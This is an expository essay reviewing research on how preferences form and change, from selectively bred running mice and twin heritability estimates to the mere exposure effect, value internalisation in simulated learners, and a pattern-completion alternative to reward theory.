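Researchers can also test how strong a reward is by making it compete with another. Thompson, Kolb and Garland (2018), in *High-runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet-taste reward*, measured how much more mice drank when given sweet drinks instead of plain water. If the selected mice find running especially rewarding, they should be less drawn to a sweet drink while they have a wheel.

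When offered three commercial sweeteners, Sweet'N Low, Equal and Splenda, selected mice with wheels increased their drinking less than controls did. Without wheels, the two groups responded similarly, so the selected mice could taste the sweeteners and liked them about as much as other mice. The difference depended on having a wheel, but lack of time to drink doesn't explain it, because both groups spent about the same number of minutes running.

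This fits a change in the reward better than any other explanation in the table, and it doesn't require the mice to learn a new task. But the result varied with the drink. Pure saccharin increased drinking in both groups without a clear difference between them, even though Sweet'N Low contained the same concentration of saccharin. Selected mice tended to drink more sugar water than controls at the high concentration, as they did with plain water, but not at the low one. None of the artificial sweeteners reduced running in either group, though they might have if the two rewards competed equally in both directions.

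The mice with wheels also came from earlier generations (42 and 53) than those without (75), so some of the difference between them could reflect changes in the lines in between. Testing both conditions in the same generation would remove this doubt. Letting the mice press levers for sweet drinks as well as for short and long runs would show whether selection changed how much they value running specifically or how willing they are to work for any reward.

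## Human preferences: inheritance, ancestry and change within a lifetime

Researchers look for signs of past selection in how people's preferences vary, because they can't breed people for patience the way Garland's group bred mice for running. If a two-speed model is right, people's preferences should be partly inherited, reflect the conditions their ancestors lived in, and stay fairly stable while behaviour adapts to new circumstances. Most of the evidence concerns patience, generosity and willingness to take risks.

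### Twins

Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. The standard method divides the variation in a preference into a genetic share A, a share C from the family environment that twins have in common, and a share E from everything else. The correlations between twins are then

identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: A/2 + C

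Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the heritability of the preference, A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation). The method assumes that identical twins are raised no more alike than fraternal twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike, the formula counts part of the effect of that treatment as genetic.

Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, compared how identical and fraternal Swedish twins made decisions in the laboratory about giving money away and taking risks. They estimated that genetic differences explain about 20 per cent of the variation in these preferences. Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic variation in financial decision-making*, found a similar figure outside the laboratory. They studied Swedish adults who had to choose from a large menu of investment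 funds after a pension reform, and found that genes explained about 25 per cent of the variation in their portfolios.

Estimates for cooperation are lower or less certain. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, asked twins how much they would contribute to a group. Heritability was fairly small, but greater when twins knew that the others had contributed a lot. One possible reason is that a generous group gives people a clear choice between contributing and free riding, so their differences show more than when they are unsure what others will do.

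Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives results from a trust game, in which one person decides how much money to hand to another, who may return some of it. Among Swedish twins, trust correlated at 0.25 for identical pairs and 0.01 for fraternal pairs. The formula gives A = 0.48 and C = −0.23, but a share can't be negative. Researchers therefore usually fit a model that keeps every share between zero and one. For these twins, the estimated heritability was 20 per cent, with a range of 3 to 38 per cent.

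### Separating preferences from mistakes

Anything that makes twins answer differently counts towards E, including a lapse of attention. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of the variation in experimentally measured risk preferences is noise. When they combined earlier twin studies, genes explained 25 per cent of the variation in risk-taking. If 40 per cent of that variation is noise, genes explain 25/60, or about 42 per cent, of the rest.

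Kettlewell and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 560 pairs of Australian twins, who made choices for real money. Their statistical model separates mistakes from preferences. In its most general versions, genes explained 36 to 48 per cent of the variation in risk aversion, which fits the calculation above, and family environment explained 8 to 15 per cent.

They later published the study as *An Analysis of Heritability in Preferences Using Behavioral Models of Decision Making*. In its online appendix, Kettlewell and colleagues show that a single study has 64 per cent of the weight in the 25 per cent average. Weighting the studies more equally raises the average to 36 per cent.

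The results for patience depend even more on the method. Earlier studies gave a combined heritability of 38 per cent, but in Kettlewell and colleagues' preferred model, genes explained none of the variation and the environment the twins shared explained 33 per cent. The difference comes from adjusting for attitudes to risk. Suppose two people both value next year's satisfaction 10 per cent less than today's, and each can have $100 now or $120 in a year. For the first person, satisfaction rises in proportion to money, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, compared with 100 for taking the money now, and they wait. For the second, satisfaction rises with the square root of money, so waiting is worth 0.9 × √120 = 9.86, compared with √100 = 10 for taking the money now, and they take it now. The second person looks less patient only because extra money loses its value faster for them, which also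 makes them more averse to risk. Without an adjustment for this, inherited risk aversion can show up in a study's results as inherited impatience.

The abstract of the published version repeats the finding about risk but doesn't mention the one about patience, so the estimate of zero needs confirmation.

A two-speed model could explain why a shared upbringing has little effect on attitudes to risk. If people inherit differences in what they find rewarding and keep learning as adults, habits from their parents' home should give way to whatever they find rewarding where they live later. Patience would be an exception if a third of the differences in patience between middle-aged adults really come from the family they grew up in.

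### From twins to particular genes

Twin studies don't identify the genes involved, so researchers look for them with genome-wide association studies, which compare people at a very large number of points in their DNA. In *Genome-wide association analyses of risk tolerance and risky behaviors* (2019), Karlsson Linnér, Biroli and colleagues studied more than a million people and found 99 regions of DNA associated with willingness to take risks. In 46 of those regions, they also found a variant associated with adventurousness or with risky driving, drinking, smoking or sexual behaviour.

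Each variant has a tiny effect. The most important one explains 0.02 per cent of the variation, and a score that combines a million variants explains about 1.6 per cent (Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, *Matthias Sutter is co-author of large-scale study published in Nature Genetics*).

Kettlewell and colleagues report that the total heritability in this study was only 5 per cent for the main measure, a yes-or-no question about willingness to take risks, and 16 per cent for a measure that combined several risky behaviours. The gap between these figures and the twin estimates could arise because a single question is a noisy measure, because the study missed rare variants, or because twin studies overestimate heritability.

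Karlsson Linnér and colleagues found no support for the links that earlier researchers had reported between risk tolerance and particular genes, including those involved in dopamine. Researchers therefore have not yet found a human counterpart to the dopamine differences between ordinary mice and mice bred for running.

A gene can also affect a preference without changing any reward. Someone who inherits a strong body may find climbing and fighting less dangerous than others do, and learn to be bold. The genes for strength would then count towards the heritability of boldness, although the person learned it through the fast process.

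### What heritability shows about selection

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people is genetic, not how much of a preference comes from genes. If every forager in the earlier example inherits the same taste for sweetness, genes explain none of the differences between them, even though selection produced the taste. Strong, steady selection tends to remove genetic differences, so high heritability can be a sign that selection was weak or favoured different preferences at different times. Heritability also depends on circumstances. If every child had the same upbringing, genes would explain a larger share of the remaining differences.

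Heritability is more useful for estimating how fast selection could change a preference. Animal breeders use the equation

R = A × S

Here S is how far parents differ from the population's average, counting each parent once for every child, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose parents are 0.1 standard deviations more patient or more willing to take risks than average, and that this continues for 20 generations, or about 500 years:

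| Source of the heritability | A | Change after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Patience, after adjusting for risk attitudes | 0 | None |
| Risk tolerance, genome-wide study | 0.05 | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Risk-taking, Cesarini and colleagues' experiment | 0.20 | 0.40 standard deviations |
| Patience, earlier twin studies combined | 0.38 | 0.76 standard deviations |

The value of S is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that A stays constant. The calculation shows that genes could change a preference noticeably within a few centuries, but only if the preference's heritability is well above zero. Heritability estimates for patience vary too widely to say whether this is possible.

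### Crops and patience

Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, argue that people are more patient today if their ancestors farmed land where waiting for a harvest paid well. In their model, adults work for two periods. They can live by hunting, gathering and simple farming, which yields R<sub>0</sub> in each period, or plant crops, which leaves them 1 unit in the first period and R<sub>1</sub> in the second. A person plants if the weight they put on the future is greater than

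ln R<sub>0</sub> / (ln R<sub>1</sub> − ln R<sub>0</sub>)

Income in the second period pays for children. If R<sub>0</sub> = 1.5 and R<sub>1</sub> = 3, people plant if their weight on the future is above 0.58, and those who plant have twice as many children as those who don't. If R<sub>1</sub> rises to 4, the threshold falls to 0.41 and planters have 2.7 times as many. Children take after their parents in patience, so patience spreads.

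The model also includes learning. Successful planting makes planters more patient, and they pass on some of this extra patience. Preferences and behaviour therefore change through the same experience, so the model doesn't cleanly separate slow selection of preferences from fast learning.

To test the theory, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories the land in each region could have produced per year with rain and simple tools. They used potential rather than actual harvests because patient people might farm better. They measured patience with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of long-term orientation, which compares countries' values. A potential yield one standard deviation higher went with a long-term orientation score about half a standard deviation higher.

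Fertile land could be linked to patience for other reasons, and Galor and Özak checked several of them:

| Alternative explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Geography affects patience in some other way | They accounted for latitude, elevation, rough terrain, access to water and variability of climate, and compared countries within continents |
| Fertile land made countries rich, and wealth made people patient | They accounted for past population density, urbanisation and income |
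| Present surroundings make people patient | They compared children of immigrants in the same country whose parents came from different places |
| Fertile land changed culture in general | They found largely no effect on trust, individualism or avoidance of uncertainty |
| Patient people moved to fertile land | They studied what happened when new crops arrived after 1500 |

The last check uses the Columbian Exchange, which brought crops such as maize and potatoes from the Americas to the Old World and took other crops in the opposite direction. A new crop raised a region's potential yield only if it could yield more than the best existing crop. Among regions with the same potential yield before 1500, the size of the gain should therefore have had little to do with how patient people already were. Larger gains were associated with greater long-term orientation, even after Galor and Özak accounted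 for later migration between countries.

These checks make it hard to explain the pattern by present surroundings alone. But neighbouring countries share much of their history, so the sample contains fewer independent cases than countries. In addition, Hofstede's index measures broad values such as thrift and perseverance rather than choices between money now and money later.

Data on the children of immigrants can't show whether patience spread through genes or culture, because children receive both from their parents. Galor and Özak favour culture as the explanation for the period after 1500. A heritability near zero would support their explanation, since selection would then have little genetic variation in patience to act on.

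### Ancient migrations

Much older events may also have shaped people's preferences. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured patience, risk-taking and other preferences. Using this survey, Anke Becker, Benjamin Enke and Armin Falk found in *Ancient Origins of the Global Variation in Economic Preferences* (2020) that two populations differ more in their preferences if their ancestors separated longer ago.

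Populations that separated early also tend to live further apart and under different conditions, but Becker and colleagues report that the pattern remains after they allow for differences in geography and income. They estimated the time since separation partly from genetic differences between populations, but this doesn't show that genes caused the differences in preferences.

The finding is also weak evidence of selection. Even if preferences changed at random in each population, through genes or customs, the typical difference between populations would increase with the square root of the time since they separated. Populations that separated 40,000 years ago would differ twice as much as those that separated 10,000 years ago. Under selection for local conditions, populations in similar surroundings would become similar even if they separated long ago. Galor and Özak's study comes closer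 to testing this because it starts from a particular feature of the environment.

### Why selection might favour impatience

Robson and Robalino derive impatience from births and deaths. A child born later adds less to a growing family line, because it starts having children of its own later, and a parent who waits may die first. The rate at which selection makes people discount the future is therefore

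discount rate = population growth rate + death rate

The human population barely grew over most of prehistory, and Robson and Robalino put the ordinary death rate at perhaps 2 per cent a year. Together, these give a discount rate of only 2 per cent, while most estimates from outside the laboratory go up to about 5 per cent.

Rare disasters could close the gap. Using birth rates among the Ache, a people in Paraguay who lived by hunting and gathering, Robson and Robalino calculate that a population would grow by about 5.5 per cent a year if nobody died before the age of 45. Ordinary deaths reduce this to 3.5 per cent. If a disaster that only 3 per cent of people survive strikes in one year out of a hundred, long-run growth falls to about zero:

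0.055 + 0.99 × (−0.02) + 0.01 × ln 0.03 ≈ 0

Between disasters, the population still grows by 3.5 per cent a year. Having children early keeps its advantage, because a disaster reduces early and late families in the same proportion. Adding the 2 per cent death rate gives a discount rate of 5.5 per cent.

Robson and Robalino cite a 2023 genetic study as evidence that such disasters can happen. The study concluded that the number of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argued in 2025 that this collapse is probably a statistical artefact. The model doesn't depend on that disaster, but without it the size and frequency of disasters are largely guesses.

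The theory also predicts that people whose ancestors had high birth and death rates will be less patient. Robson and Robalino ask whether this could explain why surveys find Swedes patient and Egyptians impatient, but they have no data on ancestral death rates to test the idea.

### Risks that everyone shares

Robson's work on risk predicts that selection should make people more averse to risks they share with others than to equally large risks they face alone, because shared risks reduce long-run population growth. Suppose, for simplicity, that people reproduce without a partner and each has one child or three with equal probability. If each person's luck is independent, a large population doubles every generation and grows about 1,000-fold in ten generations. If everyone has the same luck, five good and five bad generations multiply the population by only 3⁵ = 243.

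Robson and Robalino describe a version of the model, by Robatto and Szentes, in which birth and death rates do not vary with age and the difference disappears. The difference generally returns when these rates depend on age.

Ryan Oprea and Robalino tested the prediction with a game in which people stack up to 50 boxes. Each box earns money unless a laser, fired at a random height, hits the stack. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. People playing alone stacked 19.5 on average, and they took less risk when their choice also applied to 30 others facing the same laser.

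People may simply be cautious with other people's money, so in another version participants chose only for themselves while the same laser threatened everyone's stack. They were again more cautious, but the extra caution disappeared when their own stack hung from the ceiling, so that they tended to lose when others won.

The effect fits the theory but seems very small. Robson and Robalino report a fall of 0.0118 in a measure of risk tolerance that averaged 0.738, which is about a fifth of a box for a person with average tolerance. They say this is similar in size to the usual difference between men and women. The laboratory groups were far smaller than the populations in the theory, so for the theory to explain the effect, people would have to carry an evolved rule into a situation where it has no effect on the survival of their kind.

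Robson and Robalino add that selection can favour preferences that adjust to the environment. If one attitude to risk leads to more children in good times and another in bad times, people who can tell which times they are in and switch attitudes will outnumber those who can't. A change in preferences within a lifetime may therefore be an inherited response. But this makes the theory harder to test, because both stable and changing preferences could fit it. A useful version of the theory would have to specify in advance which conditions change a preference and in which direction.

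### Living through booms and slumps

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to study how experience affects financial risk-taking. They compared people of different ages in the same year, who faced the same economy but had lived through different histories. People who had experienced low stock-market returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own shares, and those who owned shares put less of their money into them.

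Recent years counted for more than distant ones, especially among young people. If the weight on each past year falls linearly to zero at a person's birth, last year carries 2/age of the total weight, which is 6.7 per cent at 30 and 3.3 per cent at 60. The learning rate in Dridi and Akçay's model also falls over time.

The result may therefore reflect learning rather than a change in preferences. People with poor experiences also expected lower future returns, and this alone would lead them to buy fewer shares. Their answers about willingness to take risks suggest that their preferences changed too, unless they had their expectations in mind when they answered.

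### East and West Germans

Germany's division offers a test whose results are harder to explain by personal gain. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compares East and West Germans' views after reunification about how much the state should provide. East Germans favoured more state support, even after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for who stood to benefit. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived longer under communism.

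By Bowles's test, this looks like a change in preferences, because it lasted after the regime and its incentives had gone. But Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann pointed out in 2020 that the east already had a larger working class and more support for communist parties before the division. Many people also left for the west before the Berlin Wall went up, and they may have differed from those who stayed. These objections weaken the comparison between regions more than they weaken the finding about age.

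The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take 20 to 40 years to close. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to individuals changing their views.

### A year with a mentor

The clearest evidence that preferences can change quickly comes from a trial described in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020). Fabian Kosse and colleagues randomly chose German primary-school children from disadvantaged families to spend time with a volunteer mentor for a year. Afterwards, these children scored higher than the control group on a measure of prosociality that combined generosity, trust and concern for others. The difference was still there two years later.

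Random assignment rules out kinder families seeking out mentors as the explanation. The change also meets Bowles's test, since it lasted after the meetings ended. It could still have come from learning, with no change in what the children find rewarding. A child who enjoys company may discover that sharing makes friends, and those friends then keep rewarding the sharing after the mentor has left. To distinguish this from a change in what children find rewarding, researchers could measure anonymous giving that friends never find out about, and follow children who move to new schools.

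### How fast culture changes

Charles Perreault compared the speeds of cultural and biological change directly in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, published in 2012. He used archaeological records of human technology and measurements of animals' bodies, and calculated

rate of change = ln(later size / earlier size) / time in millions of years

If a type of arrowhead grows from 30 to 33 millimetres in a century, its rate of change is about 950 darwins. If it shrinks back to 30 in the next century, the rate over both centuries is zero. Measured rates therefore tend to be higher over shorter periods, and Perreault found this pattern in technology, as biologists had in animals. Comparing recent inventions with ancient fossils would exaggerate how fast culture changes. After he adjusted for the length of time and for how quickly each species reproduces, culture still changed faster than animals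 did.

Modern culture may not change unusually fast, however. In *The pace of modern culture* (2020), Ben Lambert and colleagues found that pop music, novels and cars changed at rates comparable to those of many animal populations. Neither study measured preferences, which may change more slowly than the objects people make.

The studies of preferences cover a wide range of speeds:

| Change | Time | Likely process |
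|---|---|---|
| Children become more prosocial | 1 year | Learning from a mentor |
| Investors become more cautious | Years to decades | Learning from returns |
| East and West Germans' views converge | 20 to 40 years | Individuals changing their minds, and new generations |
| Long-term orientation rises after new crops arrive | Up to 500 years | Cultural transmission, perhaps with some genetic selection |

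Culture could be a third process between learning and genetic selection. Genes would shape basic rewards, culture would shape values over generations, and learning would adjust behaviour to both. However, the German study suggests that culture works at more than one speed. The convergence came partly from one generation replacing another, which resembles slow selection, but more from individuals changing their minds, which resembles learning.

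A two-speed model assumes that behaviour settles before preferences change noticeably. Whether culture changes slowly enough for such a model therefore depends on the behaviour. A shopper from East Berlin could learn the prices in western shops within weeks of reunification, while views about the state took decades to change, so a model of that shopper can safely hold those views fixed. For the children with mentors, a year was long enough to change how much they gave and trusted, and they may take about as long to learn which classmates return a favour. A model that held their generosity fixed while they learned this would leave out much of what changed.

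## Liking what is familiar, and the account that does without reward

The German children with mentors and the East Germans after reunification took years to change what they valued. But people can come to like a meaningless shape within minutes, just by seeing it several times. This is hard to explain with a fixed reward, because the shape has not become more useful.

### Zajonc's experiments

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated contact with something is enough to make people like it more, even if nothing pleasant comes with it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

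Some of his evidence was correlational. High-school students liked corn, potatoes and lettuce more than asparagus, cauliflower and broccoli, which farms produced in much smaller amounts. Across seven vegetables, the rank correlation between production and liking was 0.96. But farmers may grow a lot of corn because people like it. Familiar brands were also better liked in *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings (r = 0.73), but popular brands may become familiar because people buy them.

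Zajonc therefore controlled how often people saw each item. In his first experiment, 72 people saw cards with nonsense words, which he presented as Turkish. There were 12 words, and each person saw two of them 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once. They never saw the last two. Different people saw different words often, so a pleasant-sounding word couldn't produce the result by itself. He then ran similar experiments with other material:

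| Material | During exposure | Rating afterwards | Items rated higher after 5 to 25 exposures than after 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | People looked at each word and pronounced it | How good its meaning was | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | People only looked | How good its meaning was | 11 of 12 |
| Yearbook photographs of men | People only looked | How much they might like the man | 9 of 12 |

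His test statistics imply that exposure explained roughly 7 per cent of the variation within each person's ratings of the words and 12 per cent for the photographs. The effect was reliable but modest. In the experiments with words and characters, people guessed at a meaning, which isn't quite the same as saying what they liked.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so the early exposures mattered most. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect for ordinary English words, which people have already come across many times. On a logarithmic scale, the change from 1 exposure to 11 is about 240 times as large as the change from 1,000 to 1,010.

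### How far the effect extends

Psychologists have since run more than 100 experiments on mere exposure. In a pooled analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles, liking rose with repetition and then fell for things people saw, but not for things they heard. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, but it can reverse for some material, especially after 30 or more.

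*The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* reports a typical recent result, in which 24 people preferred advertising images they had already seen to new ones. The average difference was about half its standard deviation across people (d<sub>z</sub> = 0.48).

Other experiments found limits:

- Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant. It didn't change ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones.
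- In *When twice is better than once*, people liked repeated items more only if other items came between the repetitions.
- Kail and Freeman (1973), in *Sequence redundancy, rating dimensions, and the exposure effect*, found no significant difference in preference in one experiment. In another, the effect depended on which rating scale people used.
- *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports no exposure effect for painted portraits.

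Repetition may also change what people perceive. In an experiment by Carr and colleagues, people needed to see less happiness in a familiar face than in a new one before they called it happy. Like cats, which can't taste sugar, people may therefore respond differently partly because of what they perceive, not only because of what they find rewarding.

Frequency also affects moral judgement. Björn Lindström and colleagues found in 2018 that people judged both selfish and altruistic behaviour to be more moral when it was common than when it was rare. Leibo and colleagues connect this "common-is-moral" rule of thumb with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's remark that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round. They add that familiarity is probably not the only influence on moral judgement.

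### Why familiarity is an anomaly

Leibo and colleagues call the effect of familiarity anomalous for a reward theory because the behaviour seems to come before the preference. For example, people listen to a kind of music because their family plays it, and then come to like it.

Zajonc's experiments support only part of this argument. The participants hadn't chosen the photographs they saw, so the experiments show that experience changes liking, not that behaviour does. But behaviour determines much of what people experience. Someone who joins in the family's music every evening has soon heard it hundreds of times.

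A reward function that ignores how often someone has encountered something can't make them like it more as it becomes familiar. The players in Wang and colleagues' simulations responded to everyone's recent payoffs, and those in Yaman and colleagues' model responded to payments from neighbours, so neither would come to value an apple tree or a role merely because it was familiar.

### A reward for familiar things

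Selection could instead supply a reward that depends on a person's history. One simple version is

r = v + b(1 − q<sup>n</sup>) − dn

Here v is the reward from the thing itself, and n is the number of harmless encounters with it so far. b is the most that familiarity can add, q is the share of the initial wariness that remains after each encounter, and d is the amount that boredom subtracts per encounter. Selection sets b, q and d, which stay fixed for life, while n changes with experience.

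Suppose that b = 1, q = 0.8 and d = 0.02. A folk song has v = 2, and a dance track that the listener never hears has v = 2.5:

| Times the listener has heard the folk song | Familiarity minus boredom | Reward from the folk song | Preferred music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | Dance track |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.18 | Dance track |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2.57 | Folk song |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.69 | Folk song |
| 30 | 0.40 | 2.40 | Dance track |

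The listener's preference changes twice, but the rule that produces it stays the same. A two-speed model can therefore explain the anomaly if selection acts on the rule and experience acts on n. The formula also implies that chance can have lasting effects. If two songs have the same v and the listener happens to hear one first, the listener is more likely to choose that song again.

Zajonc suggested why selection might favour such a rule. Animals that avoid new things are less likely to come to harm, but their fear of a new thing should fade if nothing bad happens. Suppose that one in five unfamiliar plants is poisonous, and that a poisonous plant makes people ill half the time they eat it. After one harmless meal, the chance that the plant is poisonous falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and after three it falls to 3 per cent. A reward that rises quickly and then levels off would follow the same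 pattern as the chance that the plant is safe.

He also measured people's skin conductance, which rises when they are aroused. The response to a nonsense word weakened with each exposure until it levelled off after seven or eight. This fits the idea that wariness fades, but people could also have been losing interest.

Curiosity is hard to square with this explanation, because people and animals often turn towards something new. Zajonc replied that looking at a thing doesn't mean liking it. He cited research by Albert Harrison, in which the items one group of people explored more tended to be those another group liked less, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. But selection can also favour a liking for novelty. The bird in Singh and colleagues' corridors did best with a reward for actions it had not taken recently, because the worm was always somewhere new. A theorist who can explain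 both tastes needs to say in advance when each should appear.

The formula makes testable predictions. An encounter followed by harm shouldn't add to liking, so it would fail if people came to like a shape just as much when a mild shock followed it each time as when no shock did. If selection produced the rule, breeders should also be able to change it. They could choose animals that prefer familiar objects, then test their descendants with objects that none of their ancestors had met. If b didn't change after many generations of selection, that would count against an evolved bonus.

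Existing evidence rules out the simplest version. The formula adds the same bonus to every item, but Delplanque and colleagues found no gain for unpleasant smells. It also counts every repetition, although consecutive repetitions don't seem to increase liking. A theorist could exclude bad smells on the grounds that they are not harmless encounters, and let n count only encounters separated in time. Both changes are plausible, but each adds a rule to fit a known result.

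### Other rewards that people acquire

Experience can change a reward in ways other than familiarity. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence on which incentives are innate in people and animals and which are acquired. It distinguishes ends, which are valuable in themselves, from means, which are useful only for getting something else. For example, money is an end for a miser but a means for someone who wants only what it can buy.

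If a light regularly comes before food, rats will later press a lever just to see the light. It is often hard to tell whether they value the light itself or still expect food. John Parkinson and colleagues separated these explanations in 2005. They taught rats to associate a cue with sugar water, then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed the lever for the cue, which shows that they had come to value the cue itself.

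This goes beyond the usual account of secondary rewards, in which a cue is valuable only because of what it predicts. But it doesn't explain mere exposure, because the cue became rewarding by appearing with food, while Zajonc's characters weren't paired with anything.

Experience also affects how much an innate reward is worth. In another experiment that Rigoli describes, rats learned to press a lever for food while they were hungry. Later, when they were full, they pressed just as often as hungry rats, as long as no food came. They stopped only after they had eaten the food while full and found that they no longer wanted it.

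People can also acquire rewards from each other. Rigoli argues that people sometimes adopt the ends they see others pursuing, and that this tendency may have evolved because it helps people learn from others and cooperate. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulate a related process, in which a learner adopts the values of a caregiver. The learner's total reward is

U = R<sub>e</sub> + P·R<sub>s</sub> + (1 − P)·R<sub>i</sub>

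R<sub>e</sub> is the reward from the environment and R<sub>s</sub> is the caregiver's approval. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. R<sub>i</sub> is an internal reward from a neural network that has learned to predict what the caregiver would approve of.

In the simulation, the learner moves around a small grid. Each forward step carries a penalty of 0.045, and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the learner reaches a green square. A route of four forward steps is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is there. Without the caregiver or an internal reward, the same route is worth −0.18, so the learner does better by staying where it is.

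After the caregiver left, learners without the internal reward soon stopped going to the square, but those with it continued to reach the square as often as learners whose caregiver stayed. After training in grids with one obstacle, learners with the internal reward also used it to improve in grids with five, where their results did not differ significantly from those of learners who still had a caregiver.

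Internalising other people's approval is a change in preference by Bowles's test, because a cleaner who had done so would carry on cleaning without payment. Yaman and colleagues' cleaners would soon stop if they weren't paid.

Internalisation can also go wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward on only a twelfth of the data, learners went round in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square. The internal reward misled them much as a taste for sugar misleads a forager who moves to a town where sugar is cheap, but the cause was too little experience with the caregiver, not a change in the environment.

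Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that a learner needs some innate motivation and machinery to acquire values in this way. Their formula starts with a learner who already cares about approval. Selection could have supplied that concern, and learning then determines what the learner comes to value through it.

### Choosing without reward

Leibo and colleagues propose to drop reward from the theory altogether. They suggest that part of the brain works like a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what is likely to come next. They call this network p. People make a choice as if they were answering three questions:

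1. What is going on here?
2. Who am I in this situation?
3. What would someone like me do about it?

In Leibo and colleagues' account, perception and memory bring relevant information to mind, and p completes the pattern with an action. People don't have to literally ask themselves these questions. When p completes the same pattern again and again, the answer becomes part of the network. For example, a person may first refuse meat because they remember that they are a vegetarian. Later, meat doesn't occur to them as an option, even when it is on sale.

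In this theory, a preference is a fact about what p is likely to produce. A person prefers x to y in a certain context if

p(x | context) ≥ p(y | context)

Suppose someone remembers many happy evenings of folk music and few of dancing. They conclude that they are the kind of person who likes folk music, and p makes folk music the more likely choice. The ranking can change with context. At home, p might give folk music a probability of 0.7 and dance music 0.3, while at a nightclub the numbers might be 0.1 and 0.9.

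Leibo and colleagues argue that no single scale of reward can combine all the influences on a person. They imagine someone who belongs to a group that forbids alcohol and to a whisky club that prefers smoky varieties. The first group has no view on which whisky is best, so its disapproval and the club's enthusiasm can't be measured in a common unit. In their view, the person follows one group's standards or the other's depending on the situation. But a reward theorist could let the reward depend on the situation too, just as the reward from food depends on hunger.

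### Reproducing a reward theory's predictions

To show that their theory can explain as much as a reward theory, Leibo and colleagues imagine giving p a description of a game that includes the aim of maximising a quantity r, the current state, and a question about what the player will do next. If p is powerful enough, it will output the action that maximises r, perhaps after some reasoning. Completing a pattern can therefore produce any choice that maximising r would produce. If the player makes a mistake, either p is too weak or its reasoning has gone wrong.

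This argument shows that the theory can express the same predictions, but not that it would have produced them on its own, because someone still has to put r into the description. The theory predicts that a hungry forager will look for sweet plants only if p contains, or perception supplies, the idea that hungry people look for sweet food. Otherwise p could just as easily continue the story with the forager sitting down and starving.

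In the 2026 version of the theory, Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives such as prices and punishments. They claim only that pattern completion can explain these responses equally well. They also present the careful weighing of consequences as something people learn from their community. An economist whose paper violates the standard rules of rational choice will have it rejected, and a manager who can't justify a decision by its costs and benefits may get into trouble.

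One of their examples is bow making among the Hadza, who hunt for most of their meat. Expert bow makers produce effective bows but don't know some of the design trade-offs. Most of the bow makers in the study justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them.

This is good evidence against the idea that people work out every choice from an accurate model of the world, but weaker evidence against the idea that they learn from reward. The learners in most two-speed simulations also lack an accurate model of their environment and repeat whatever has worked. People may copy the elders because successful hunting and other people's approval are rewarding.

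### Which theory is simpler?

Leibo and colleagues accept that both kinds of theory are general enough to fit all the facts, so they argue for theirs on grounds of simplicity. In 2024 they gave two reasons:

- Both theories need a network that represents common sense, but a reward theory also needs a reward function. Modellers find these functions hard to write, and one that works in one study often fails in another.
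- Tastes have causes, such as upbringing and social position. Pattern completion lets these causes shape preferences directly, while a reward theory has to add something new, such as a second timescale.

They compare the additions to epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make predictions match observations. In 2026 they make the argument by counting assumptions. A reward theory needs a mechanism for maximising and a utility function for every context, while theirs needs only pattern completion.

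The count leaves out what p has to contain. A preference in Wang and colleagues' simulations consists of 14 numbers, whereas p has to represent the common sense of a whole culture. Leibo and colleagues can reply that a realistic reward theory of human behaviour would also need this knowledge. That is fair if the aim is to predict what adults will do at a wedding, but the two-speed simulations explain how cooperation might arise among learners who begin with no culture.

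They also assume that p already makes choices that reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". So some preferences are present from the beginning, and the theory explains how experience changes them.

Where those first preferences come from depends on how p was trained. In 2024 Leibo and colleagues suggested that p could learn by predicting what happens next and comparing the prediction with the outcome. This could teach a child what people usually do, but accurate prediction doesn't favour one outcome over another. A baby could predict its own hunger perfectly and still have no reason to cry for milk. They allow for influences that don't come from other people, such as the pain of touching a fire, but they would still need to explain why pain discourages people and sweetness attracts them.

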